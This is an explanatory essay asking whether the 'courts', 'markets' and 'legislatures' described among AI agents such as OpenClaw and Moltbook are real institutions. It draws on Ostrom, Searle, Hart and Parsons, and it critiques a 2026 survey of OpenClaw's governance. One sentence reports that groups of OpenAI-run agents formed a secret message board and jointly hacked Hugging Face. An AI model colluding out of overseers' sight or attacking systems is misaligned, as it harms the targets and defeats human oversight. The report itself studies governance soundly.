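# Courts, markets and legislatures for AI agents: when the comparison with human institutions holds

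## What are AI agent ecosystems, and why are they described as having courts and markets?

An AI agent is a computer program that takes a series of actions towards a goal. Most agents today run on a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, which produces text by predicting what comes next. While a chatbot answers a question and stops, an agent might search a mailbox, read what it finds, place an order and then choose its next step based on the result. An agent ecosystem consists of many agents, often belonging to different people, that interact through shared platforms. Researchers borrow much of their language for these ecosystems from human public life. They describe agents as bringing disputes to "courts", trading in "markets" and working under "constitutions" that "legislatures" amend.

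How literally to take those words matters in practice. A company told that a "court" reviews its agents' disputes will expect a hearing, reasons and perhaps an appeal, which the software may not provide.

### Agents, principals and the systems they form

The software around a language model, which engineers call a harness, turns the model into an agent. In *Anchoring Distributed Agency*, a 2018 chapter revised in 2026, Boer and Sileno describe the harness as an engine that keeps the memory, runs the decision loop, carries out the model's calls to outside tools, recovers from errors and maintains the security boundaries. The developers of OpenClaw, a free personal agent, give the modest example of an agent that watches a parent's inbox for emails from the children's school and sends a Telegram message when homework is due.

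The parent in that example is the agent's principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. Lawyers and economists have long used the term for anyone who delegates a task. Systems of many agents differ mainly in who the agents' principals are. In a pipeline, one company designs every agent, gives each its part of a single job and can rewrite or stop any of them. AI companies often split large assignments this way to finish them faster. Boer and Sileno note that developers often call the parts of such a system agents even when their autonomy is limited and a central program directs the whole workflow.

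In an open ecosystem, the agents answer to different principals, and nobody can rewrite them all. *What a group of AI agents talked about*, a New York Times report published in The Indian Express in the autumn of 2026, describes a small example. While 22 technology founders and investors had dinner in New York, 14 of their agents met in an online chatroom. The organiser, Dorothy Chang, limited the chat to 30 minutes, banned links and told the agents to share only what their owners had agreed to share. Chang could set rules for the room, but the other guests' agents still belonged to those guests and had their own instructions.

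However, common ownership does not guarantee a common plan. The Indian Express reports that in July 2026, large groups of agents, all run by OpenAI, formed a secret message board and worked together to hack the AI company Hugging Face.

Agents from different makers need shared protocols, meaning agreed formats for what one program sends another. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) and an announcement by the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry body that sets login standards, cover the four main kinds:

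- Messaging: Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents find one another, hand over tasks and exchange results across company boundaries.
- Tool access: the Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools, data and applications.
- Payment: Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) carries verifiable evidence that a user authorised a purchase.
- Identity: A2A's signed "agent cards" let agents verify one another cryptographically, and a FIDO working group is drafting ways for a service to check that an agent acts for an authenticated user.

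These protocols are already in commercial use. More than 150 organisations back A2A, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, and it runs in supply chains, financial services and mobile phones. AP2 settles a question that Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, puts as "Who is allowed to do what, on whose behalf, and under what constraints?" But an agent with valid credentials and a genuine mandate can still do a job badly, or compete for a scarce resource with another agent that is equally authorised. Much of the discussion of courts and markets is about what should happen in these cases.

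### OpenClaw and Moltbook

The best-known public example of an ecosystem grew up around OpenClaw. SiliconANGLE's *OpenClaw just gave everyone version 2.0 and it comes with major updates* (2026) compares it to a digital secretary that runs on the user's computer or in the cloud. Users give it instructions through ordinary messaging apps and choose which company's language model it uses. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version in November 2025, and after two changes of name it became OpenClaw at the end of January 2026. In February he announced that he was moving to OpenAI and leaving the project to a non-profit foundation. Version 2.0 came out on 30 August 2026, with code from 933 contributors.

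Matt Schlicht, an entrepreneur, launched Moltbook on 28 January 2026 as a social network for these agents. It resembles the forum site Reddit, with communities, posts, comments and votes, except that humans are only supposed to read. A person signs an agent up by telling it to read a file of instructions. The agent then registers and receives an access key and a link its owner can use to claim the account. According to the site's documentation, the agent should return every 30 minutes to read, reply and vote.

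Communities with institutional names appeared within days. Scott Alexander's *Best Of Moltbook*, on Astral Codex Ten, describes a forum for legal advice to agents and a community called "The Claw Republic", which called itself the "first government & society of molts". Alexander thought ordinary agents had probably founded many such communities, but warned that a human might be behind any particularly interesting post.

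Moltbook's size depends on whether one counts active agents, registered agents, verified agents or owners. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analysed over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. Moltbook reported 2.92 million registered agents on 1 October 2026 but listed only 214,000 (7.3%) as verified and linked to a human, according to *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026) in the Brazilian magazine Exame. In February the security firm Wiz found an exposed database in which about 17,000 owners had some 1.5 million agents, an average of nearly 90 each.

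Meta bought the site in March 2026, and it is still running. In Exame's sample, ten accounts wrote 52% of the posts between June and September, whereas the ten busiest accounts wrote 6% during the first viral weeks. Posts about consciousness have dwindled, and more than a quarter of the sample is now about engineering agents. Researchers have also gathered a good deal of data on whether the agents influence one another at all.

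### Where the institutional vocabulary came from

Researchers were describing programs in social terms more than three decades before Moltbook. The phrase "social laws" goes back at least to Shoham and Tennenholtz's *On the Synthesis of Useful Social Laws for Artificial Agent Societies* (1992). In *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (1995), the same two computer scientists applied the idea to mobile robots. They asked which rules a designer should fix in advance so that many programs, from many programmers, could operate side by side. A simple example would be a rule that every robot keeps to the right in a corridor, which limits each robot's freedom slightly but means that robots don't have to negotiate every time they meet.

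Tennenholtz (1998) pointed out that this approach assumed agents would obey whatever law the designer supplied. If each agent has a different designer, some laws may be irrational for some agents to follow, so a useful law must also be stable, meaning that agents have reason to keep it. Whether the agents share a designer is also the difference between a pipeline of language-model agents and an ecosystem of them.

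A wider field, called normative multi-agent systems, formed around these problems. It studies groups of autonomous programs whose designers specify what the programs ought to do as well as what they can do. By 2005 the field had its own symposium, and Guido Boella, Leon van der Torre and Harko Verhagen wrote the introduction to its proceedings, AISB's *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2005).

A group in Barcelona used the vocabulary most literally, building what it called electronic institutions. *Engineering Multi-agent Systems as Electronic Institutions* (Sierra, Rodríguez-Aguilar and colleagues, 2004) gives a practical motive: the internet was making applications more complex, and ideas borrowed from organisations could make them easier to design and maintain. *Engineering Open Multi-Agent Systems as Electronic Institutions* (Esteva, de la Cruz and colleagues, 2004) defines an electronic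 institution as a formal statement of the rules of interaction, including what agents may and may not do.

*AMELI* (Esteva, Rosell and colleagues, 2004) then presented a second program, which could run any institution written in the group's specification language. It was middleware, software that sits between other programs and carries their traffic. The system attached a "governor" to each agent, and every message between the agent and the institution had to pass through it. The governor tracked the state of the proceedings and forwarded only messages that the rules allowed at that moment. In an auction on this model, a bid sent after the close would never reach the auctioneer. Specialists call this regimentation because it makes the forbidden act impossible, whereas enforcement in the narrower sense detects the act and attaches a consequence.

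Few of these systems found practical use. Boer and Sileno describe the institutional analogies of that period as largely theoretical design metaphors, and find surprisingly little of the research reflected in today's agents. The vocabulary has since returned. In December 2025, *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) proposed "Institutional AI", an architecture that would build oversight into groups of interacting models. The same Italian group published a full account the following month in *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026), which discusses electronic institutions by name. It centers on a "governance graph", a mathematical map of who can act, what others can observe, which actions carry penalties and how the system records and reviews evidence.

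### The argument for institutional design

Advocates of this revival all argue that agents that each behave well can still produce a bad result together. AI developers put most of their safety work into alignment, which means making a model act as its designers and users intend, and they mostly test one model at a time. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a position paper for a 2026 machine-learning conference, argues that this is not enough because agents share tools, decision authority and finite resources, which together form "artificial commons". Commons are prone to familiar problems, such as overuse and free-riding, whether their users are people or agents.

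In an invented example, three shops each run a purchasing agent, and all three agents look up wholesale prices through one shared service. If R requests arrive in a minute, the service answers a fraction 1 − R/120 of them, so it drops a larger share as it gets busier. Each agent can send 20 or 30 requests a minute, and each shop wants as many answers as it can get. The table shows how many answers one shop receives per minute.

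| What the other two agents send | This agent sends 20 | This agent sends 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both send 20 | 10.0 | 12.5 |
| One sends 20, one sends 30 | 8.3 | 10.0 |
| Both send 30 | 6.7 | 7.5 |

Sending 30 is better in every row, so an agent that serves its shop faithfully sends 30. When all three do so, 90 requests arrive, the service answers a quarter of them, and each shop gets 7.5 answers. If all three had sent 20, each shop would have got 10. None of the agents has lied, disobeyed its owner or broken a rule, so an inspector who examined each one separately would find nothing to correct.

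Developers could in principle train the agents to be more considerate, but the shops choose their own agents. An agent that holds back alone gets 6.7 answers while its two rivals get 10 each, so its owner has good reason to replace it. Changing the agents' environment works better. If the service withholds three answers a minute from any agent that sends more than 20 requests, 20 becomes the better choice in every row, because sending 30 gains an agent at most 2.5 answers before the penalty. Pierucci and colleagues generalize this by changing the research question from "Which prompts or training make an agent comply?" to "Which environments make compliance its best response?"

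The argument is sound but limited. The example works because the service can count requests exactly and penalise the right agent at no cost. The position paper lists costly enforcement and "punishment cascades" among the failures to expect, and it mainly proposes a programme of tests for agents inside different institutions. Bisconti and colleagues also call their classification of collective risks conceptual and preliminary, with experiments to follow. The argument supports having a rule, but it doesn't show that the rule has to come from anything like a court or a legislature. If one company owned all three agents, it could set the limit at 20 itself.

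Boer and Sileno make a bolder claim, that the institutions in a sense already exist. When a company lets an agent execute contracts or sort patients by urgency, the system's design determines who may see what, who has which duties, who must produce evidence and who can contest a decision. They regard these as institutional functions, whether or not anyone calls them that.

The same code can be given different names, though, as the price service shows. An engineer would call the three withheld answers a rate limit, an economist might call them a congestion charge, and someone writing a paper on agent societies could describe them as a fine that a regulator imposes under a constitution. This raises two questions about the courts, markets, legislatures and schools that people now find among AI agents: which of them are real counterparts of the human institutions, and how can anyone tell a working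 institution from a mechanism that only has its name?

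## What makes an arrangement an institution rather than a mechanism?

The price service's code alone doesn't show which name fits its penalty. Any difference lies in how the code relates to the people and agents around it. Economists, philosophers and lawyers have given four main accounts of that relation. These accounts were written with humans in mind, so each needs some adapting before it applies to software. They disagree even about simple cases such as driving on the right.

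### The rules of the game

The economist Douglass North called institutions "the rules of the game" of a society, meaning the constraints people devise to shape their dealings with one another. *Institutions, rules, and equilibria* (Hindriks and Guala, 2014) describes this as the most popular characterisation in the literature. In *Understanding Institutional Diversity* (2005), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom defines institutions as the prescriptions people use to organise any repeated and structured interaction, in families and sports leagues as well as in governments.

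That definition is so broad that a list of instructions given to every agent on a platform might qualify. Ostrom narrows it by separating rules-in-form, which are written down, from rules-in-use, which participants know and act on. For example, a French law of 1799 that forbade women to wear trousers was still in force in 2010, although nobody had tried to apply it for a long time. *Laws, norms, and the Institutional Analysis and Development framework* distinguishes laws that roughly match the working rules, laws that match them only with the help of social norms, and laws with no evident relation to them. A "constitution" that a developer pastes into fifty agents' prompts could belong to any of these groups, and the only way to tell which is to observe how the agents behave.

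Sue Crawford and Ostrom, in *A Grammar of Institutions* (1995), proposed a standard form for writing down such prescriptions. It has five slots: the attributes of the people it applies to, a "deontic" (may, must or must not), an aim, the conditions, and an "or else". The table fills the slots for three examples from the longer version in Ostrom's book.

| Slot | Phone calls | Office microwave | Village livestock |
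|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes | The person who placed the call | Anyone who uses it | All villagers |
| Deontic | (none) | Must | Must not |
| Aim | Calls back | Clean up their own mess | Let animals trample the irrigation channels |
| Conditions | When the line drops | Always | Always |
| Or else | (none) | (none) | The animals' owner pays a fine |
| Type | Shared strategy | Norm | Rule |

A norm becomes a rule when it gains an "or else", a consequence for breaking it, but writing that consequence down is not enough. The group must have chosen it collectively. Another rule or norm must change what somebody may do after a breach, for example by letting them take a neighbour's money or cow, which is normally forbidden. Somebody must also have the job of watching for breaches. A village can meet these conditions and make its own rule without a government to enforce it.

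The limit in the price service fits the form: an agent must not send more than 20 requests in any minute, or else the service, which monitors the requests, withholds three answers. But whether the limit is a rule in this sense depends on who chose the penalty, which the code doesn't show. The limit is a rule if the three shops agreed on the penalty. If the service's owner set the penalty alone, it is closer to a consequence the shops weigh when deciding how many requests to send.

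A norm can also work without an "or else". Crawford and Ostrom add a term called delta to each player's payoff for what the player gains by obeying a prescription or loses by breaking it. Part of delta is internal, such as pride or guilt, and part is external, such as reputation. In the price service, a bare norm of restraint would hold if every agent lost more by breaking it than the 2.5 answers it can gain. It is doubtful that a program can feel guilt, but a bad reputation still matters, because a shop loses money if other traders refuse to deal with its agent.

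### Statuses, rights and duties

The philosopher John Searle thinks accounts like these miss what is special about institutions. *What Is an Institution?* (Searle, 2007) defines an institution as a collectively accepted system of rules that lets people create institutional facts. The rules typically have the form "X counts as Y in context C", as when certain printed bills count as money in the United States. Philosophers call these constitutive rules because they create the thing they govern, whereas a regulative rule such as "drive on the right" governs something people could do anyway.

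Unlike a knife, which cuts because of its shape, a twenty-dollar bill buys lunch only because people accept it as money. Searle (2015), in *Status functions and institutional facts*, calls this kind of function a status function. Every status function carries what he calls deontic powers (rights, duties, permissions and authorisations), which give people reasons to act that don't depend on what they want. For example, someone who has promised to help a friend move house has a reason to turn up even if they would rather stay in bed. By this test, driving on the right is a legal requirement but not an institution like money or marriage, because it doesn't create rights and duties in the way they do.

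Software designers have long used Searle's "counts as" formula. In many artificial institutions, which are programs that assign shared meanings to what agents do, sending a message counts as making a bid, or a transfer counts as a payment. However, Cunha, Hübner and de Brito (2021), in *Coupling purposes with status-functions in artificial institutions*, found that in most of this work designers use the status only as a label to which they attach further regulations. An agent that wants a book may have no way of learning that making a "payment" will get it one. A designer can therefore easily write "this module counts as a judge", but Searle would also ask who accepts the module as a judge, and which rights and duties follow from that.

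### Rules that participants expect one another to follow

Hindriks and Guala try to combine the rule-based accounts with game theory. They begin with American highways where the posted limit is 65 miles an hour, many drivers go up to 75, and the police largely tolerate it. Drivers have a reason to stay below 75 and the police have a reason not to stop those who do, so the effective limit is about 75. Game theorists call this an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can do better by changing only their own behavior, given what the others do.

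Their main example involves two people and one field. If both use it, they fight and get 0 each. If neither does, each gets 1. If only one does, that person gets 2 and the other gets 1. Suppose both follow the rule "use the field if you were there first, otherwise leave it". A latecomer who uses the field anyway drops from 1 to 0, and a first arrival who leaves it drops from 2 to 1, so neither has a reason to break the rule. If each arrives first half the time, each averages 1.5.

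Male speckled wood butterflies settle contests over patches of sunlight in much the same way, and the intruder nearly always loses. Hindriks and Guala don't think butterflies have institutions, because a butterfly cannot put the rule into symbols or adopt a different one. They therefore define institutions as "rules in equilibrium", meaning rules that participants can represent to themselves and that each participant follows because the others do.

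Once the penalty exists, each agent does best by sending 20 requests to the price service whatever the other two send, so no agent has to think about the others. Hindriks and Guala exclude patterns that each player could follow independently, and by the same reasoning the agents' restraint would not be an institution. The shops may still have one, if each keeps paying for the service because it expects the others to accept the limit too. An agent that gives way in a queue only because its prompt orders it to would also fail the test, because it would keep giving way even if told that all the other agents had stopped.

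Hindriks and Guala also argue that their account absorbs Searle's. They split the rule "The first to occupy a field has the right to its exclusive use" into two statements, that the first occupier owns the field and that an owner has the right to use it. The word "owns" is then a convenient way to link the condition, occupying the field first, to the consequence, having the right to use it. Searle objects that the original strategies only told each player when to use the field, and that no set of instructions entails that anybody has a right. He is correct that the right doesn't follow from the strategies, since the word "right" first appears in Hindriks and Guala's summary of them. But his objection doesn't undermine their explanation of why people keep to such rules.

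### Rules about rules

In *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argues that a gunman who demands money obliges his victim to pay, but the victim has no obligation to. A conscript has an obligation to report for service even if he has bribed the police and has no chance of being punished. People in the conscript's group use the rule requiring service as a standard, so a breach is a reason for criticism or punishment as well as a sign that punishment is likely. Hart calls this way of using a rule the internal point of view. An agent that stays below 20 requests only to avoid the penalty is, so far, in the position of the gunman's victim.

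Primary rules impose duties, and secondary rules confer powers over them. EBSCO's *The Concept of Law by H. L. A. Hart* summarises three kinds of secondary rule. A rule of recognition identifies which primary rules are valid, rules of change specify how to enact or repeal them, and rules of adjudication authorise particular people to decide whether somebody has broken one. Among AI agents, a rule of change might provide that a two-thirds vote of registered agents replaces the old spending limit. The rule would be effective only if the other agents, or the people running them, then treated the new limit as valid.

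Secondary rules also help explain how an institution outlives its members. Hart faults the older theory that law consists of a sovereign's orders partly because it can't explain how legislative authority continues from one ruler to the next. People's habit of obeying one ruler doesn't automatically extend to a successor, but a rule can give the authority to whoever holds the office.

### What an agent ought not to do and what it cannot do

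The governors of the early electronic institutions blocked forbidden messages, an approach called regimentation. The price service instead uses enforcement, since it allows excess requests but penalises them. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) treats the two as alternative ways to control norms, and explains that researchers developed enforcement because regimenting every action is often difficult or impossible. *Governing Governance* (2017) adds that blocking an action outright prevents justified exceptions, such as when a driver has to break the speed limit in an emergency.

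Whether an unbreakable rule counts as a norm is disputed. Crawford and Ostrom's grammar implies that it doesn't, because the act a norm requires must be avoidable as well as possible, and a prescription cannot influence someone who had no other option. *Social rules for agent systems* (2020) similarly assumes that agents can violate social, moral and legal norms. Designers who favour regimentation can reply that a locked door carries out the rule against entering better than any fine. Both sides have a point, since the owner who decided to lock the door had a choice and may have been following a rule, while the person standing in front of it has no choice.

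Boer and Sileno argue that computer scientists habitually confuse forbidding an action with making it impossible. They draw on the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld, who in 1913 separated duties and liberties from powers and disabilities. A tenant, for example, has a duty not to wreck the flat but can still wreck it. The tenant has no power to sell the flat, however, so signing a deed of sale changes nothing, and nobody needs to punish the attempt. When an operating system blocks a user from writing to a file, it makes the user unable to do so, but engineers say the user lacks "permission", as though the system had prohibited the action.

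The confusion matters most when harmless steps cause harm in combination. Boer and Sileno give the example of a denial-of-service attack, in which a flood of individually acceptable requests brings a system down. The price service has a mild version of this problem. Its access list shows that each shop's agent may send requests, but it can't specify that an agent ought not to send 30 even though it can.

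Hohfeld's distinction also supports a partial defence of regimentation. A late bid that never reaches the auctioneer resembles the tenant's deed of sale, because the bidder has tried to use a power that has lapsed. Human institutions have many such limits, and software that blocks an invalid act can be a fair counterpart of them, though it is a poor counterpart of a duty. The requirement that participants could have done otherwise therefore applies to rules meant to impose duties, but need not apply to every rule in the system.

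### Do the agents have to accept anything?

Searle's account is the hardest for AI agents to satisfy. A group must collectively accept that something or someone has a status, and its members must be able to act on the resulting duties even when they don't want to. Searle knows of no animal other than humans that can do this. When a language model writes "I accept the ruling", it is writing what people often write in that position, so the sentence is weak evidence that anything in the system amounts to acceptance. If nothing does, then on Searle's view a thousand agents exchanging tokens they call money have a regular pattern of exchange but no money.

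One reply is that behaviour and expectations are enough for an institution. Hindriks and Guala define collective acceptance as whatever mental states institutions need, and suggest that preferences, expectations and common knowledge may be enough. Boer and Sileno go further. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, they hold that observers can treat something as an agent when ascribing beliefs and intentions to it yields reliable predictions, and that whether those states literally exist is irrelevant for practical purposes. Language-model agents also pass the test that the butterflies failed, since they can read an unfamiliar rule and condition their behaviour on it.

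Searle replies that expectations are not the kind of thing that can create a duty, since his obligation to keep a promise would remain even if most people broke most of theirs. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to explain what an obligation is, but it matters less to a shop owner who only wants to know whether the other agents will keep to the limit. Still, an arrangement that rests on expectations alone is only as reliable as those expectations. If an update to one company's model changes how its agents behave, the others may have reason to adjust but no grounds to complain.

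The other reply is that human acceptance supplies the status. A banknote has no attitudes, but it is money because people accept it. Three shop owners could likewise agree that a program's decision counts as settling a dispute between them. Not everyone affected needs to have the right attitude. *Hart avec Kant* (2009) reduces Hart's theory to the idea that a legal system exists when its officials take the internal point of view. Here, the officials could be the people who run the platform.

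This second reply is safer because it requires no theory of machine minds. Its drawback is that the institution then belongs to the people, and the agents are its instruments or subjects. It also gives little reason to call a community such as Moltbook's "Claw Republic" an institution, unless some humans treat its government's decisions as binding.

### Six criteria

The following list combines these authors' accounts, though none of them proposes the list itself. Each item names the source it draws on most.

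- Identifiable rules: participants or their principals can find out which rules are in force, and conduct broadly follows them. This combines Ostrom's rules-in-use, Hart's rule of recognition and the shared expectations in Hindriks and Guala.
- Real alternatives: those whom a duty is supposed to bind could act otherwise. The source is Crawford and Ostrom's requirement that an aim be avoidable, together with Boer and Sileno's distinction between "ought not" and "cannot".
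- Consequences: something follows from a breach, and someone has the task of noticing it. This is the "or else" of the institutional grammar.
- Recognised powers: some participants can change what others may, must or can do, and the others treat the change as valid. It comes from Searle's deontic powers and Hart's secondary rules.
- Survival of changes in membership: rules and decisions stay in force when individual participants leave or a new model replaces an old one. Hart's point about continuity is the basis.
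- Anchoring: the arrangement has working ties to the law, property and people outside the computer system. Boer and Sileno take up this idea from work on online institutions.

The six criteria are better used to describe an arrangement than to decide whether it qualifies as an institution, because the accounts behind them conflict. The rule of driving on the right meets the first three but confers hardly any powers, so game theorists use it as a textbook case while Searle excludes it. Hart's conscript has an obligation even when he is unlikely to face any consequence for disobeying. It also matters who satisfies a criterion. The price service gives the agents real alternatives, but any recognised powers belong to its owner.

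### One "judge" in three versions

Suppose the price service records 30 requests from one agent in a minute. The agent's log shows 20, and the other ten were automatic repeats after the service failed to respond. A module called the "judge", a language model with a page of instructions, has to decide whether the agent broke the limit.

In the first version, one company owns the service and all the agents, and the judge is a fixed step in the company's program. The program sends the judge the service's log, the judge returns "over" or "not over", and the next step cuts the agent's quota if the result is "over". The agents never see the limit and cannot submit their own logs. The company can delete the step without taking a right away from anyone. An engineer would call this judge a classifier, and that is a complete description of it.

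In the second version the agents belong to three different shops, and the service publishes both the limit and the penalty. An agent can exceed the limit. If one seems to have done so, the judge compares the two logs, and if it finds that the agent went over, the service withholds three answers. This is enforcement, because the agents know the rule, can choose to break it and face a consequence if they do. But the finding's only effect is to trigger the penalty. Boer and Sileno argue that anyone who automates an institutional function must say how a challenge to a decision reaches someone with the power to revise it. Here the service's owner can overrule the judge or switch it off, but a shop that thinks the finding is wrong has nobody to tell.

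In the third version, the shops and the service have signed terms under which a ruling by whoever holds the office of judge counts as a decision between them. The judge finds that the repeats were the service's fault. The shop then has a right to three extra answers, and the service has a duty to supply them and can no longer suspend the agent over the incident. The service's software might still block the extra answers, but that would be a breach of the terms as well as a bug. The terms also set out who appoints the judge, which person hears appeals and how the parties may change the limit. Earlier rulings stand when a newer language model takes over the office, and a shop can take the signed terms to an ordinary court.

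The third version meets all six criteria, but it isn't necessarily the best design. It costs more to run, and its judge may reason badly. A company that owns every agent has little use for rights between them and would sensibly choose the first version. The three modules could use the same model with the same instructions and reach the same finding in every dispute, and then nobody could tell them apart by their findings.

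## Does doing the same job make it the same institution?

The three judges in the price-service example could reach the same finding in every dispute, and a functionalist would therefore treat them alike. On this view, settling disputes is what makes something a court, so anything that settles disputes among AI agents is to that extent their court, no matter who appointed it. The view is attractive partly because it avoids the question of whether a program can accept a rule. It has a long history in sociology, philosophy and comparative law, and was the basis for an unusually detailed 2026 survey of the institutions that one agent ecosystem has and lacks.

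### Four functions and sixteen institutions

The American sociologist Talcott Parsons argued in the 1950s that every lasting society has to do four things. It must get resources from its surroundings (adaptation), set and pursue common goals (goal attainment), keep its members working together (integration), and pass on its values and habits (latency, or pattern maintenance). The scheme is usually called AGIL, after the initials. A fishing village, for example, has to catch fish, decide when to repair the harbour wall, settle quarrels over nets and teach its children.

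Parsons then applied the same four functions to each of the four areas, making sixteen in all. The village's economy also needs resources, goals, cooperation and settled habits, and so do its politics, community life and culture. Courts fall under integration within integration, because rules hold the community together and courts keep those rules consistent.

In April 2026, Ruan, in *Governance by Design* (2026), turned the sixteen functions into a list of institutions that an internet-wide society of agents should have. Ruan, who works at a blockchain organisation called the NetX Foundation, then checked the list against OpenClaw and more than fifty projects around it. These include Moltbook and ClawHub, a public registry of "skills", which are add-on packages that give an agent new abilities. The evidence is public and runs to March 2026, so it predates OpenClaw's version 2.0. Each institution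 gets a yes or a no on four indicators:

- Infrastructure: does it have the technical means to work?
- Operation: is something actively doing the job?
- Coordination: does it exchange anything with the other institutions?
- Normative grounding: do its operations follow written values or principles?

A mechanism counts as a yes only if it has a published specification or dedicated infrastructure, a record of use, and a purpose specific to governance. The table shows how many yeses out of four each institution received, with some of Ruan's names simplified.

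| Area | Adaptation | Goal attainment | Integration | Pattern maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Investment: 1 | Production: 2 | Enterprise: 1 | Economic commitments: 1 |
| Politics | Administration: 0 | Executive: 2 | Legislature: 1 | Constitutional authority: 0 |
| Community | Interest representation: 0 | Citizenship and enforcement: 2 | Judiciary: 0 | Membership standards: 1 |
| Values | Education and certification: 0 | Kinship and socialisation: 0 | Moral community: 1 | Ultimate values: 0 |

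The score for citizenship and enforcement shows how the method works. Ruan expects this institution to give members standing, rights and obligations, to detect violations and to apply graduated penalties. In January 2026 the security company Koi found 1,184 malicious skills on ClawHub. OpenClaw responded by having VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, check the skills, and by automatically hiding any skill that received three strikes. Infrastructure gets a yes because these tools exist, and operation gets a yes because they are used. Coordination gets a no because nothing connects the tools to a judiciary or to any economic penalty. Normative grounding gets a no because there is no principle for deciding how severe a penalty should be.

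OpenClaw gets 12 yeses out of 64, or 19%. Nine are for infrastructure, three are for operation, and none are for coordination or normative grounding. Ruan also looked for twelve pathways between the four areas, along which money, political power, influence and commitments to values should flow, such as funds from the economy to governing bodies. Three existed in a rudimentary form, but none worked. The lack of working pathways already follows from the scores, because Ruan holds that a pathway cannot work unless an institution at one end has coordination, and no institution had it.

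The survey is most useful for identifying what is missing. Ruan compares OpenClaw to a city with police but no courts, since the registry can hide a skill but offers its publisher no appeal. The person who uploaded the malicious skills had no deposit to lose and could return with any other GitHub account more than a week old. These gaps exist whether or not one agrees with Parsons. A search for software with institutional names would have missed them, because it can only find software that exists.

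### Is the software really part of an institution?

The "yes" verdicts are harder to defend than the "no" verdicts. VirusTotal, for instance, counts towards both production and citizenship. Counting it twice isn't wrong in itself, since one piece of software can do two jobs, and checking skills for malware is plainly a kind of quality control. Ruan notes elsewhere, though, that a proper production institution would certify what a skill can do, which a malware scanner doesn't. The case for citizenship is weaker, because the scanner examines files and has no bearing on who belongs to a community or what rights they have. Ruan's notes also record no membership standing and no tiers of rights. Hiding a harmful skill is a consequence for a breach, so the evidence supports the "enforcement" in the institution's name but not the "citizenship".

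The legislature's only yes is for MoltDAO, a program that lets people and agents submit proposals and vote on them with digital dollars. It runs on a test network, where the coins have no real value, and Ruan describes it as a hackathon-stage project with no documented governance actions. An unused voting program isn't acting as a legislature. Ruan's three requirements include a record of use, so the score should be 0. Ruan's explanation of the method does give 0, but the results table gives 1.

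Moltbook is counted as infrastructure for a moral community because agents can interact there. Reddit and Discord are not counted towards interest representation because they are general-purpose social media rather than governance infrastructure. But Moltbook is also general-purpose social media, with a design copied from Reddit, so if that reason excludes Reddit and Discord, it should exclude Moltbook too.

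Similar doubts apply to the payment systems that count towards investment and the identity standards that count towards membership. Six of the twelve yeses belong to institutions that have infrastructure but nothing in operation. Without those six yeses, OpenClaw would score 6 out of 64, or 9%.

Ruan's sensitivity analysis takes eight borderline cases and gets a score of 17% if they are all decided strictly and 30% if they are all decided generously. The headline claim of "at most 19%" is therefore puzzling, especially as Ruan also calls the score a lower bound. Two of the extra yeses in the generous version are for coordination, although Ruan reports that coordination stays at zero in both versions. OpenClaw scores badly however these cases are decided, but its total depends on how much a piece of software must do before it counts as part of an institution, which Parsons's theory doesn't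 specify.

Two raters who scored the indicators separately mostly agreed (Cohen's kappa was 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement). Both had training in Parsons's theory, so their agreement is evidence that trained people can apply the scheme consistently, but not that the scheme identifies institutions.

### What a part does and why it is there

Philosophers have two main accounts of what a function is, and the accounts give different answers about OpenClaw. Robert Cummins argued in 1975 that a part's function is what it contributes to whichever ability of a larger system we want to explain. The heart's function is to pump if we are explaining how the body circulates blood. Its thumping sound would also have a function if we were explaining how doctors detect heart disease.

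Larry Wright had proposed a narrower account in 1973, in which a thing's function is an effect that also explains why the thing is there. Animals have hearts because pumping blood kept their ancestors alive. The thump is a side effect, even though doctors find it useful, because it doesn't explain why animals have hearts.

Ruan's scores measure functions in roughly Cummins's sense, so they depend on which abilities the inspector decides to look for. For example, Ruan compares the sixteen institutions with Ostrom's eight design principles for managing shared resources, such as clear boundaries, monitoring and cheap ways to resolve conflicts. Ostrom's principles correspond to eight of the sixteen institutions, none of them in the bottom row of the table. An inspector who used Ostrom's list would therefore never report that OpenClaw lacks institutions for passing on values, which Ruan considers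 its most serious gap. Ruan's explanation is that Ostrom studied communities whose members already shared stable values, while a designer of agent societies can't assume that. This is a fair argument for the longer list, but it rests on a judgement about what agent societies need, which the scoring can't test.

On Wright's account, the function of a software feature depends on its history. OpenClaw hides skills automatically because someone wanted harmful skills out of sight, so enforcement is that feature's function. Neither Moltbook's founder nor Meta needed Moltbook to uphold anyone's morals, so if its agents do sometimes correct one another's conduct, that is a side effect, like the thump of a heart. The distinction matters in practice because an engineer who breaks the hiding feature will get a bug report, but nobody is responsible for noticing if Moltbook's agents stop correcting one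 another.

It is harder to say why an arrangement exists when nobody designed it. The social theorist Jon Elster complained that his colleagues often explained an institution just by pointing to somebody who benefited from it. In 1979 he set out five conditions that have to hold before a pattern of behaviour can be explained by its function for a group:

1. The benefit is an effect of the pattern.
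2. It is good for the group.
3. The people who produce the pattern don't intend the benefit.
4. The group doesn't recognise the benefit, or at least doesn't realise that the pattern causes it.
5. The benefit keeps the pattern going, through a feedback loop that passes through the group.

Conditions 3 and 4 exclude cases where an ordinary explanation is enough. If developers install a scanner to catch malware, their intention explains why it is there. Condition 5 is the one social scientists most often fail to establish.

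Suppose that agents on a forum regularly warn one another against risky instructions, and that this makes the forum safer. To explain the warnings by this benefit, a researcher would have to show that the benefit keeps the warnings going. For example, owners might prefer safe forums and so keep their agents on forums where warnings are common, which would cause the agents that give warnings to multiply. But the agents may give warnings only because the company that made their model trained it to be cautious. The warnings would then continue even if they didn't make the forum safer, and the next model update could end them even if the forum became dangerous without them.

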